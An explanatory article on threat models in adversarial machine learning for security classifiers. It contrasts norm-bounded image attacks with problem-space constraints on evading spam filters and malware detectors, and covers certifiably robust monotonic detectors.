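# Threat models for machine learning in security: the limits set by real objects and the effects of time

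## What a threat model is, and what the one built for images assumes

A threat model is an explicit statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and limits. Security engineers write one before they judge a system because no system withstands every attacker, so any claim that a system is secure should specify the attacker. In machine learning, threat models belong to adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can mislead models that learn from data and how to make them harder to mislead.

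Many machine learning models detect spam, malicious programs (malware), network intrusions, phishing sites or fraudulent payments, and some of their mistakes benefit attackers. The dominant threat model in the research literature, though, was developed for image recognition. It lets an attacker change every pixel of a photograph slightly and requires a fixed classifier to keep giving the right label. How well this threat model applies to malware or fraud depends on two things it leaves out: the limits that real objects place on an attacker, and how attackers and defenders change over time.

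*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, counts the threat model as part of the defence because a claim of robustness has to be falsifiable. If a model's designers report that it resists attack without saying which attacks, their claim is either impossible to refute or easy to refute, for instance by swapping the input for a completely different one. The guide divides the threat model into the usual three parts: the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

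### A spam filter and its attackers

A simple spam filter classifies emails by their words. It turns each message into a list of numbers, with a 1 for each word in its vocabulary that occurs in the message and a 0 for each that doesn't. These numbers are the features, the list is the feature vector, and the procedure that produces it is the feature mapping. The filter has learned a weight for each word from messages that people have already labelled. It adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total exceeds 2. Suppose "prize" weighs 3, "winner" 2, "claim" 1, "meeting" −2, and every other word 0. A message with the first three words scores 6, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer misspells "prize" as "pr1ze", the score drops to 3, which is still too high. If the spammer also adds "meeting", the score drops to 1 and the filter lets the message through.

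That is an evasion attack: the attacker alters an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. The altered message is an adversarial example. The attacks researchers described around 2004 worked much like this. Biggio and Roli (2017) explain in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade, that the attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, which kept the edits few and the message readable.

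In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data instead. For example, a spammer can send junk mail full of ordinary words. Users mark it as spam, the filter retrains on it, and words like "meeting" gain positive weights, so the filter starts to block real mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a real statistical filter, useless. They also demonstrated a focused version that stops a victim from receiving particular emails.

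Biggio and Roli classify these two spammers' goals as violations of integrity and availability. An attacker who violates integrity gets spam through while the filter keeps working for everyone else. An attacker who violates availability makes the filter block so much ordinary mail that it is no longer useful. An attacker can also violate privacy by using the filter's responses to learn about the model or the mail it was trained on. Any of these attacks may target a particular person or anyone at all. If the model has more than two labels, the attacker may want a specific wrong label or accept any wrong label.

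The spammer might know four things about the filter: its training data, features, learning algorithm and final weights. With white-box access, the spammer knows all four and can use them to work out which words to change. With black-box access, the spammer can only submit messages, called queries, and see how the filter classifies them, perhaps by opening an account with the same mail provider and sending mail to it. Many cases fall between these two. For instance, a spammer can collect mail, train a substitute filter on it, find edits that get past the substitute, and then try them on the real filter, where they often work too.

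Biggio and Roli also caution that some papers have used the term "black-box" as if the attacker knew nothing. The attacker always knows what task the model performs, and must know roughly what kind of features it uses. For example, if a malware detector monitors programs while they run, inserting code that never executes will not affect it, and an attacker who doesn't realise this will waste every query.

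Carlini and colleagues still want defenders to plan for white-box access. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography. It says that a designer may keep a key secret, because a leaked key is easy to replace, but must assume that the enemy knows how everything else works. Planning for white-box access also has a practical advantage, because a defence that survives white-box attacks will also survive black-box ones, while a defence that survives black-box attacks may not survive white-box ones.

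What remains is capability, which covers both where the attacker can intervene (training data, or only new inputs) and what changes the attacker can make there. The spammer may reword a message freely but has to leave in the advertisement and a working link. Biggio and Roli put goal, knowledge and capability into one optimisation problem. For a single evasion attempt it reads

$$x^{\star} = \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta)$$

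Here $\theta$ stands for what the attacker knows, $A$ measures how well a candidate input $x'$ serves the attacker's goal, and $\Phi(x)$ is the set of inputs the attacker can produce from $x$. Much of the argument over realistic threat models is about what belongs in $\Phi$.

### From spam to photographs

Biggio and Roli wrote their review partly to correct the misconception that research on attacks against machine learning began with deep learning. They trace the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to fool linear spam filters. In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published the first broad classification of attacks on learning systems, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, with intrusion detection and spam filtering in mind. Huang, Joseph and colleagues extended that work in *Adversarial Machine Learning* and discussed how each application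 limits what an adversary can do. The scheme has lasted, and the taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), still sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, along with the stage of the model's life at which they occur.

Research on attacks against image recognition began with a different question. In 2013 and 2014 Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, and searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. Instead, the altered pictures looked the same to a person, but the network labelled them differently. This finding soon attracted more interest than the older security work, and many people came to see the search for a minimal change, which made sense as a test of a network's stability, as part of what an attack is.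 Biggio and Roli call this the main misconception about evasion. An attacker who can change an input by a certain amount has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, and would do better to use the full amount to make the model confidently wrong.

### The norm-bounded game

The standard image formulation is short. Let $f$ be a trained classifier, $x$ an image and $y$ its correct label. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

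$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The second condition makes this a norm-bounded perturbation. A norm is a mathematical measure of size, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker may use. The choice of $p$ determines how size is measured. For $p = \infty$, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a limit of 8/255 as a typical example. This lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. For $p = 2$, the size is the straight-line distance between the two images. For $p = 0$, it is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.

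An attack program usually finds $\delta$ by following the gradient of the model's loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. It calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this while keeping $\delta$ within the limit. Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when every image has been attacked this way.

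*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a conference lecture, explains the limit on distance as a way to label attack images automatically. Testing a classifier on inputs from outside the test set requires knowing the right answers, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. If $\epsilon$ is small enough that no permitted change can turn a 3 into a 7, every point within that distance of $x$ has the same label as $x$. On this view, the limit has little to do with hiding changes from human eyes, and $\epsilon$ should be as large as it can be without making the labels wrong.

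In the notation above, the image game sets $\Phi(x)$ equal to that ball. This makes four assumptions, each of which fails for a spam filter or a malware detector.

One assumption of the threat model built for images is that the attacker can change every feature independently. This is close to true for an image, because the features are the pixels. A malware author edits a program, and the detector computes features from it, so one edit may change several features together, and some features may be changeable in only one direction. Biggio and Roli mention detectors that count instructions. An attacker can raise the counts by inserting instructions that never run, but may not be able to lower them, since the program may need the instructions it has.

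The game also assumes that a small change preserves meaning, and it implicitly limits the attacker to small changes. One wrong character in the link makes a spam email useless, but the spammer can rewrite all the text around the link without harming it. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the altered program must keep its malicious behaviour but the size of the alteration may not matter.

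The threat model built for images also assumes that the attacker is given a picture from the test set to start from. A spammer, however, writes their own message and can throw it away and write another.

Finally, the threat model for images assumes that the classifier doesn't change. Mail providers, however, retrain their filters, and spammers respond. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005, where word-based filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. The spammers then covered the images with random noise, and the defenders trained new classifiers on visual features. Ordinary mail also changes over the years, which is known as concept drift, so a filter can become less accurate even without an attacker.

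### The case against the standard rules

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), is the fullest criticism of the image threat model as a model of security. They found well over fifty defence papers that claimed a security motive and made nearly the same assumptions: the starting image is drawn at random from the data, and the perturbation has a bounded norm. To find out which real attackers would be bound by these restrictions, they sorted attackers by how much freedom they have over the input.

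| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person can detect | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirate stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face-recognition cameras while guards look on |
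| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content or payload | Spam that still advertises; malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The norm-bounded game is closest to the top row, for which Gilmer and colleagues could find no convincing example. They grant that attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will make a visible one, or start from a different input. In the bottom three rows, which cover spam and malware, the attacker chooses the starting input. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware writers would limit themselves to small modifications of a randomly chosen malicious program, let alone modifications that are small as measured in the defender's features.

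They also asked whether the attacker has an easier way to the same end. Papers on adversarial examples often open with a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car. Designing such a sign takes skill, and it may fail in different light or from another angle. Knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable. Similarly, a driver trying to evade a traffic camera can buy a spray meant to overexpose the number plate in photographs. If it works, a human reviewer can't read the plate either.

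The norm is a poor measure even of what many authors wanted it to capture, which is whether people would notice a change. Hardly anyone would notice if a whole photograph shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images that change is large under every such norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence of the time for handwritten digits, which had survived many attempts to break it at $\epsilon = 0.3$ in the $p = \infty$ norm. When they altered only background pixels, away from the strokes, anyone could still read the digits, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also caused a misclassification after a median of six queries, without any knowledge of the model. Nobody had claimed that the defence would resist such changes, so these results don't refute it. They do suggest that a defender can learn little from high accuracy within a norm limit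 about attackers who ignore that limit.

In an even simpler attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, then uses that one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. They point out that many published defences make it easier, because they increase robustness inside the ball but also raise the error rate on normal data. They conclude that higher test error should count as lower security.

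Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, recorded a dissent on this point in its text. He argued that errors that are easy to find, that repeat reliably or that many models share can matter more to security than the overall number of errors. He would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers will appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular defence was worth having only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers who used the specified norm-bounded attack. This seems a sensible way to frame the choice, but it requires an estimate of how common attackers of that exact kind are, and there may be no good evidence for one.

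Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection from this criticism. One spam study did limit the number of features an attacker could change, but it gave a realistic justification for the limit. They object to limits that nobody has justified in terms of an attacker. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and similarly concluded that most of the relevant adversaries can't make small, precise changes to a model's inputs, and that nothing requires them to keep their changes small.

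### The reply, and how far it reaches

People who defend the norm-bounded game mostly concede that it is unrealistic. Goodfellow calls it a toy, the fruit fly of the field, and says it doesn't model real security problems. Carlini and colleagues describe it as highly limited. They defend it as a test problem, for two reasons.

The first ground is precision, which lets two laboratories that use the same norm and the same $\epsilon$ compare results. If a paper claims robustness to changes of up to 1.5 in the $p = 2$ norm, a successful attack within that bound refutes the claim. A successful attack under some other norm is worth knowing about but does not refute it. Research on attacks against large language models usually sets no bound on the attacker and has no formal definition of success. Rando and colleagues argue that this has made progress harder to measure, even though the old toy problem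 remains largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) makes a similar case for formal constraints as a common basis for comparing defences. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) takes a middle position, crediting simplified problems with driving research forward but advising against concentrating too heavily on any single one.

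The second reason is that a model that lacks robustness inside the ball almost certainly lacks it outside too, according to Carlini and colleagues. They add that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness to realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues likewise call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient.

Much of this holds up. Anyone can check a $\delta$ that flips the label, and it proves that the model gives a wrong answer where the right answer is known. A pass is never as conclusive. Calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every case, so researchers report how a model performed against the attacks they tried. By 2018, three papers by Carlini and others had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than reported. Some defences come with a mathematical proof, but the proof covers only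 one particular ball. Goodfellow had hoped that solving the toy problem would produce a method that also worked beyond it. By his own account, the best results came instead from training directly against the measure, and the gains didn't extend beyond the ball.

Demonstrating a flaw in a model does not by itself demonstrate a security vulnerability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. If the policy is that no malware may run on a company's machines, a misclassified feature vector does not violate it. An attacker would need a working program with that feature vector, a way to deliver it, and some luck getting past any other defences.

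The inference from failure also requires that the realistic attacker can do at least everything the norm-bounded attacker can do, that is, that $\Phi(x)$ contains the ball. This holds for someone who uploads image files to an online classifier, but not for the spammer. A $p = \infty$ attack with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on the word filter above may well succeed by lowering the feature for "prize" to 0.7 and raising the one for "meeting" to 0.3, but no real email has those feature values, because a word is either present or absent. The spammer's actual trick, one misspelling and one added word, changes two features by 1 each and so lies far outside the ball. For a detector like this, a score from the norm-bounded test can overstate or understate the danger, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

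## The formal theory of attacks on real objects

To test a detector fairly, a researcher has to describe what its attackers can produce. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out a general way to do this in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. They designed their scheme mainly for software, but it also describes attacks on images, speech, text and PDF files. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) published an extended journal version under the same title.

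### From an object to its features

The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of real objects that a detector classifies, such as programs or emails. The feature space $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of feature vectors, and the feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For example, a detector for Android apps might use a 1 or a 0 to record whether an app requests a given permission, has a given web address in its code or can display a given screen.

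The detector bases its decision on $x$ alone. Suppose the attacker wants the label $t$, which for a malware author is "harmless", and let $h_i(x)$ measure how well $x$ fits label $i$. Pierazzi and colleagues use the objective

$$f_t(x) = \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

which is negative when $t$ fits better than every other label. For a detector with two labels and one score, this amounts to the score itself, measured from the threshold: positive means detected and negative means missed. An attacker who wants a safety margin can insist on $f_t(x) < -\kappa$ for some positive $\kappa$.

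An attack in feature space looks for the change $\delta$ that lowers this objective most:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} f_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \models \Omega$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies", and $\Omega$ is a set of rules for how the features can change. For images, $\Omega$ usually contains a norm limit and the range of valid pixel values. For software, it often gives each feature its own lower and upper limits, so some features can rise but not fall.

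However, the solution is a list of numbers, while the attacker needs a program $z'$ that can be installed on a phone and whose features are $x + \delta^*$. Finding such a program is the inverse feature-mapping problem.

Turning a vector back into an object is a problem because $\varphi$ usually has no inverse. Different objects can share a vector. For example, the spam filter ignores word order, so "claim prize" and "prize claim" have the same vector. Other vectors correspond to no object, such as the one for an email that contains 0.7 of a word. Even when a suitable program exists, its vector does not specify how to write it.

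Attackers of image models can get around the lack of an inverse. A deep network computes internal features from the pixels, and many pictures may produce the same features, so this mapping has no inverse either. But it is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how slight changes to the pixels affect the features and use this gradient to work out how to change the pixels.

A malware author can't use gradients to find edits to a program directly. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, and the software that extracts the features parses files, matches text and counts things, none of which has a useful gradient. A malware author with full knowledge of the model can still work out which features are worth changing, but has to find the edits that change them another way.

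### Four constraints on the altered object

A transformation $T$ turns one object into another by adding, removing or replacing something. Attackers can apply several in a row, and $\mathbf{T}$ stands for the whole sequence. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that $\mathbf{T}(z)$ has to meet. Earlier papers had mentioned each constraint, but none had presented them as a set.

The available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$, are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. A malware author may be able to add code to a compiled app but not safely remove any. Someone attacking an image classifier can set each pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who wants to fool face recognition with patterned glasses can use only colours that a printer can reproduce.

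Preserved semantics means that the object still does or depicts the same thing as before. Malware that stole passwords must still steal them, and a picture of a cat must still show a cat. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so the formal definition uses a suite of automated tests, $\Upsilon$, each of which compares the original with the altered version. A test may run both programs on the same input and check that they produce the same output. An altered object can pass every test and still have lost behavior that the tests don't check. For example, if the tests only check that an app installs and opens without errors, an app that has lost its password-stealing code can pass them.

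An object is plausible if a person who inspects it would take it for a normal member of its kind. The tests for plausibility, $\Pi$, are usually manual. Altered source code should look as if a programmer wrote it, and some researchers have asked developers to judge whether it does. Changes to images usually have to be invisible, though patterned glasses only need to look like glasses that someone might wear.

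Image researchers normally use a single norm limit as a proxy for both preserved semantics and plausibility. A program, however, may work perfectly but look bizarre to an analyst, or look ordinary but no longer work, and measuring the distance between feature vectors will not reveal either problem.

Robustness to preprocessing concerns what happens to the object before the model receives it. A defender may delete code that never runs or ignore permissions that an app requests but never uses. Image services compress pictures and may filter out noise. If $\Lambda$ is the set of such operations, the definition requires $A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every $A$ in it. Read literally, this is stricter than an attacker needs, since compression changes almost any picture a little. The attacker only needs the model to still make its mistake afterwards. In the abstract of the extended version,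 Cortellazzi and colleagues call this constraint "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces that an alteration leaves.

These four make up the problem-space constraints, $\Gamma = \{\mathcal{T}, \Upsilon, \Pi, \Lambda\}$. They define the set of inputs that an attacker can produce from a given starting point, which Biggio and Roli's general formula left open. They also determine $\Omega$, because what an attacker can do to a program determines how its features can change. $\Gamma$ can't be recovered from $\Omega$, however, because some constraints don't involve the features. For example, an attacker may need to keep an app about as large as harmless apps usually are, and no rule about features can express that if size isn't one of them.

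### Side-effect features

Suppose an attacker wants an app to make a certain request to the operating system because harmless apps often make it. The request needs valid parameters, and the app has to import the code that the request depends on. If two pieces of code use the same name, one of them needs a new name. Each of these repairs may change other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and collect them in a vector $\eta$, so that the altered program has the features

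$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" compares the repairs that keep an altered program valid to projection in numerical optimisation, where an algorithm steps outside the permitted region and then moves to a point inside it. The attacker works out the ideal vector $x + \delta^*$, finds that no valid program has it, and settles for a program with a different vector. The side effects are the difference between the two vectors. Because they come from the repairs rather than the gradient, they may raise or lower the score.

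A problem-space attack is then the following optimisation problem:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\arg\min_{\mathbf{T} \in \mathcal{T}} \quad & f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) = f_t(x + \delta^* + \eta) \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \tau(z, \mathbf{T}(z)) = 1 \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon \\
& \pi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = 1 \quad \text{for every test } \pi \in \Pi \\
& A(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z) \quad \text{for every operation } A \in \Lambda
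\end{aligned}
$$

A value of 1 means that the object passes the test. The attacker chooses among edits to the object, and the chosen edits determine the feature vector. The formula contains no norm, though the tests in a particular application may include one.

A hypothetical malware detector illustrates the role of side effects. It adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is positive. A malicious app scores +1.0. Its author notices that a map screen common in harmless apps has a weight of −1.2. Adding that feature should lower the score to −0.2, so the attack succeeds in feature space.

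But the map screen needs permission to read the phone's location, which has a weight of +0.3, and its code contains a web address with a weight of +0.2. These side effects add +0.5, so the real app scores +0.3 and the detector flags it again.

The author then adds a weather panel with a weight of −0.6. The panel also needs the location permission, but the app already requests it, so nothing else changes. The score falls to −0.3 and the detector misses the app.

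| Step | Change in score | Score | Detected? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original malware | | +1.0 | Yes |
| Map screen, as planned in feature space | −1.2 | −0.2 | No |
| Side effects of the map screen | +0.5 | +0.3 | Yes |
| Weather panel | −0.6 | −0.3 | No |

Adding the same panel to the original app would have lowered the score by only 0.3, because the panel would also have added the location permission. An edit's side effects therefore depend on the program being edited. The first attempt would also have worked if the author had aimed for a score below −0.5, because side effects of +0.5 would still have left it negative. This is a practical reason for setting a margin $\kappa$.

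Pierazzi and colleagues point out that if $\delta^*$ is the best possible change under $\Omega$, no real program can do better than $x + \delta^*$, although one may do equally well. If the attacker instead stopped at the first negative score, as the malware author did with the map screen, side effects can make the result better or worse.

An attacker has to search for a solution to the problem. One approach is to make random edits, see which ones help, and build on those. An attack on PDF detectors did this with genetic programming. Another approach is to use the gradient to pick desirable features, then look for edits that roughly produce them, perhaps from a stock of code fragments whose features the attacker has already measured. Some attacks combine the two.

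Researchers disagree about how well an attacker can predict side effects. Pierazzi and colleagues hold that calculating the exact impact of side effects in advance is generally infeasible in domains like software, because nobody can write the problem-space constraints as a formula. In *DroidBreaker*, a paper on attacks against Android malware detectors, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) reply that an attacker can calculate it for small edits. They build a matrix $E$ with one column for each available edit and one row for each feature. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it hides the feature and 0 if it has no effect. If the detector is linear with weights $w$, then $w^{\top}E$ gives the net effect of each edit on the score, including side effects.

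In their illustration, an edit with a net effect of −0.5 is a better choice than the edit that hides a heavily weighted feature. Hiding that feature looks like the best move because of its large weight, but the edit also introduces another feature whose weight cancels the gain. They report that simple text matching was enough to fill in the matrix for DREBIN, a well-known research detector that records which components an app contains.

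The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Scano and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly predict everything that comes along when an attacker transplants a large component with all its dependencies, so they make smaller edits. In their matrix, each edit has a fixed effect, apart from a correction that stops a yes-or-no feature from counting twice. That correction would handle the weather panel, but it wouldn't help if an edit required different repairs in different programs.

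### When an attack exists

The formalisation comes with two theorems. One gives a necessary condition: a real attack on $z$ can exist only if an attack in feature space exists under $\Omega$. In symbols,

$$\exists\, \mathbf{T}:\ \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\ f_t(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))) < 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \exists\, \delta \models \Omega:\ f_t(x+\delta) < 0$$

To prove this, suppose some valid sequence of edits gets the malware past the detector. Let $\delta^{\dagger}$ be the sum of the edits' changes to the features. Since the problem-space constraints determine $\Omega$, any change that valid edits can make to the features satisfies $\Omega$, so $\delta^{\dagger}$ is a successful attack in feature space.

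A defender can read this backwards. If no $\delta$ that satisfies $\Omega$ produces a negative score, then no real program derived from $z$ will get through, and the defender has shown this without writing a single one. But the argument works only if $\Omega$ covers every vector that the attacker can really reach:

$$\{\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - \varphi(z) : \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma\} \subseteq \{\delta : \delta \models \Omega\}$$

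This is true by definition in the theorem, but in practice a researcher writes $\Omega$ by hand and may get it wrong. Suppose a detector gives the malware a score of +1.0, and the only features that can lower it are ten harmless ones with a weight of −0.2 each. A defender who assumes that the attacker can change at most four features will conclude that the score can't fall below +0.2 and that the detector is safe. An attacker who adds six brings it to −0.2. The defender's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on an assumed limit that attackers don't have to obey when they write apps.

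Some studies do set limits of this kind. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier study of Android malware for limiting the attacker to 20 feature changes. They also evaded a detector whose designers had spread its weights evenly to force an attacker to change more features. They concluded that counting changed features had overestimated the detector's robustness.

Side effects can also leave gaps in the coverage. If a defender assumes that permissions never change, the map screen produces a vector outside $\Omega$ when it requests the phone's location. The rules have to allow for features that change as side effects, as well as those that an attacker would want to change.

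An $\Omega$ that is too broad does less harm than one that is too narrow. It may include vectors that no working program has, so the defender may waste effort and give up accuracy to stop attacks that can't happen. But a finding that no attack exists remains valid, whereas under an $\Omega$ that is too narrow, the same finding is unreliable because real attacks may lie outside $\Omega$.

The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can also produce every change that $\Omega$ allows:

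$$\exists\, \delta^* \models \Omega:\ f_t(x+\delta^*) < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \forall\, \delta \models \Omega\ \ \exists\, \mathbf{T}:\ \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,\ \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta$$

This is the ideal case for the attacker. It holds if there are edits that change any one feature by any amount without affecting the others, since the attacker can then build $\delta^*$ one feature at a time. Someone who uploads image files is roughly in this position.

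This condition is stronger than is necessary for an attack to exist, since one successful vector that belongs to a real program would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require every successful vector to belong to a real program because the attacker may not know which ones do, and they want a condition that guarantees the attacker will find one.

They add that an attacker with exact control over some features can restrict the search to those features. For example, some Windows malware detectors read a program's raw bytes, and an attacker can append bytes to the end of the file without affecting how the program runs. The attacker can choose the appended bytes freely and without side effects, but not the bytes of the program itself.

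Most attacks on security software meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. In the map screen example, a feature-space attack existed, but the attacker could not add −1.2 alone. Neither theorem determines whether a real attack exists in such a case, and the only way to find out is to try to build one.

### A dispute over plausibility and preprocessing

Scano and colleagues agree that an attacker's edits must be feasible and that the malware must keep working, but they argue that plausibility and robustness to preprocessing should not be strict requirements.

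They object that papers call certain clean-up steps in preprocessing trivial, although no machine-learning malware detector carries them out. Deciding which code in an Android app never runs is difficult, because an app can call code indirectly, for instance by looking up its name while running. A tool that deletes the wrong code introduces new errors. However, the two detectors they cite in support are both research systems, so this evidence doesn't show whether commercial products also skip these steps.

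Scano and colleagues note that Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attacker needs an invisible change, and argue that fooling a detector and fooling an analyst are different goals. They also doubt that anyone has shown the altered apps to be plausible. Pierazzi and colleagues considered their altered apps plausible because almost all of the inserted code came from real apps, and they avoided obfuscation, the deliberate scrambling of code, because it can look suspicious. But to keep the inserted code from running, they placed it behind conditions that are always false and hard to analyse. Scano and colleagues point out that this is also obfuscation, and that nobody asked analysts whether the altered apps looked normal.

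Pierazzi and colleagues included both constraints because antivirus companies often classify a program as malicious simply for using obfuscation, and because an attack that depends on a fragile feature may not work for long. Defenders tend to change such features first when they improve a model. In their example, an attack revealed that a PDF detector had come to rely on whether a file contained font objects, a feature the defender could then easily remove.

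Both positions fit the formalisation. $\Pi$ is empty if nobody inspects the objects, and $\Lambda$ is empty if the defender does no preprocessing. Whether they are empty depends on the system under attack. For example, $\Pi$ is empty for an automated scanner that checks each upload and never refers one to a person, but not for a company whose analysts examine a sample of new apps every day.

The importance of the two constraints, plausibility and preprocessing, also depends on what the researcher wants to show. If a defender leaves them out, the attacker has more freedom, and a detector that withstands this attacker will also withstand a restricted one. Leaving them out makes it easier to support a claim that an attack would succeed in practice, but it also weakens the claim, because a simple filter or a glance from an analyst might stop the attack. It seems best for every study to specify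 both constraints in its threat model, even if the entry is "none", and to give evidence if it claims to satisfy them.

### Detectors that are robust by design

A proof of robustness that covers only small changes is no use against an attacker who can double the size of a program. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start from the attacker's edits instead. Let $M$ be the set of edits that the attacker can make. They write

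$$P \preceq_M P'$$

if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ with edits from $M$, however many it takes. This puts programs in a partial kind of order. Every program can reach itself, and if $P$ can reach $P'$ and $P'$ can reach $P''$, then $P$ can reach $P''$. Some pairs have no connection in either direction, and where an edit is reversible, each of two programs can reach the other.

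Let $s(P)$ be the detector's score for a program and $c$ the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The detector is robust if, for all programs $P$ and $P'$,

$$P \preceq_M P' \ \text{ and } \ s(P) \ge c \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s(P') \ge c$$

Under this definition, once the detector flags a program, it also flags everything the attacker can make from it. The definition uses no measure of distance between programs.

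Gimenez and colleagues reject the idea of making a malware detector robust by using only features that attackers can't change, because an attacker can alter almost any feature to some extent by adding useless material to the file. But adding material is often easier than removing it, so they look for monotonic features, which the attacker's edits can raise but never lower. They combine these with a monotonic classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If both properties hold, no permitted edit can lower the score, so the detector is robust.

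In the invented example, adding the map screen and the weather panel lowered the malware's score because they had negative weights. A monotonic linear detector has no negative weights, so malware that scores +1.0 can't get below +1.0 by adding features. But the detector also can't use features typical of harmless apps as evidence that an app is harmless, and without that useful evidence it will tend to make more mistakes.

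The features need as much care as the classifier. The number of functions a program imports is monotonic if the attacker can add imports but not remove them. But many standard feature sets contain proportions that are not monotonic. For example, an attacker can lower the proportion of a given byte in a program's readable text by adding text made of other bytes. Gimenez and colleagues therefore chose by hand 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to reduce without the malware's source code, including the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions.

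They also argue for the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one. The simplest argument uses the detector's verdict, which is 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless". If the detector is robust, no permitted edit can turn a 1 into a 0, so the verdict is itself a monotonic feature, and a detector that repeats it is monotonic. Their published proof uses scores instead of verdicts and needs an extra assumption, because their definition allows a score to fall as long as it stays above the threshold. Either way, the result shows that suitable features exist whenever a robust detector exists, but not how to find them.

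Gimenez and colleagues propose ERDALT, a method that learns these features from examples of attacks. Windows offers pairs of functions that do nearly the same job, and an attacker may be able to replace one with the other. This lowers the first function's count by 1 and raises the second's by 1, so neither count is monotonic, but their sum doesn't change. ERDALT trains a layer to form weighted sums of this kind, penalizes it whenever a known edit would lower a sum, and passes the sums to a monotonic network.

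If each edit changes the features by one of a finite list of vectors, and no vector on the list lowers any of the sums, then no sequence of those edits can lower them either, because the effects add up. The resulting detector is provably robust if the list is complete. In practice, ERDALT learns from a sample of attacks (1,033 in the experiment), so its designers claim only empirical robustness.

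They tested the detectors on 200 malware samples that each had correctly flagged, using eight existing attack programs with a time limit of one minute per attack. The table compares some of the results. EMBER is a standard set of several thousand features. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Samples that no attack got through |
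|---|---|---:|---:|
| Monotonic network | 40 chosen by hand | 69.0% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | 40 chosen by hand | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 40 chosen by hand | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Monotonic network | EMBER | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

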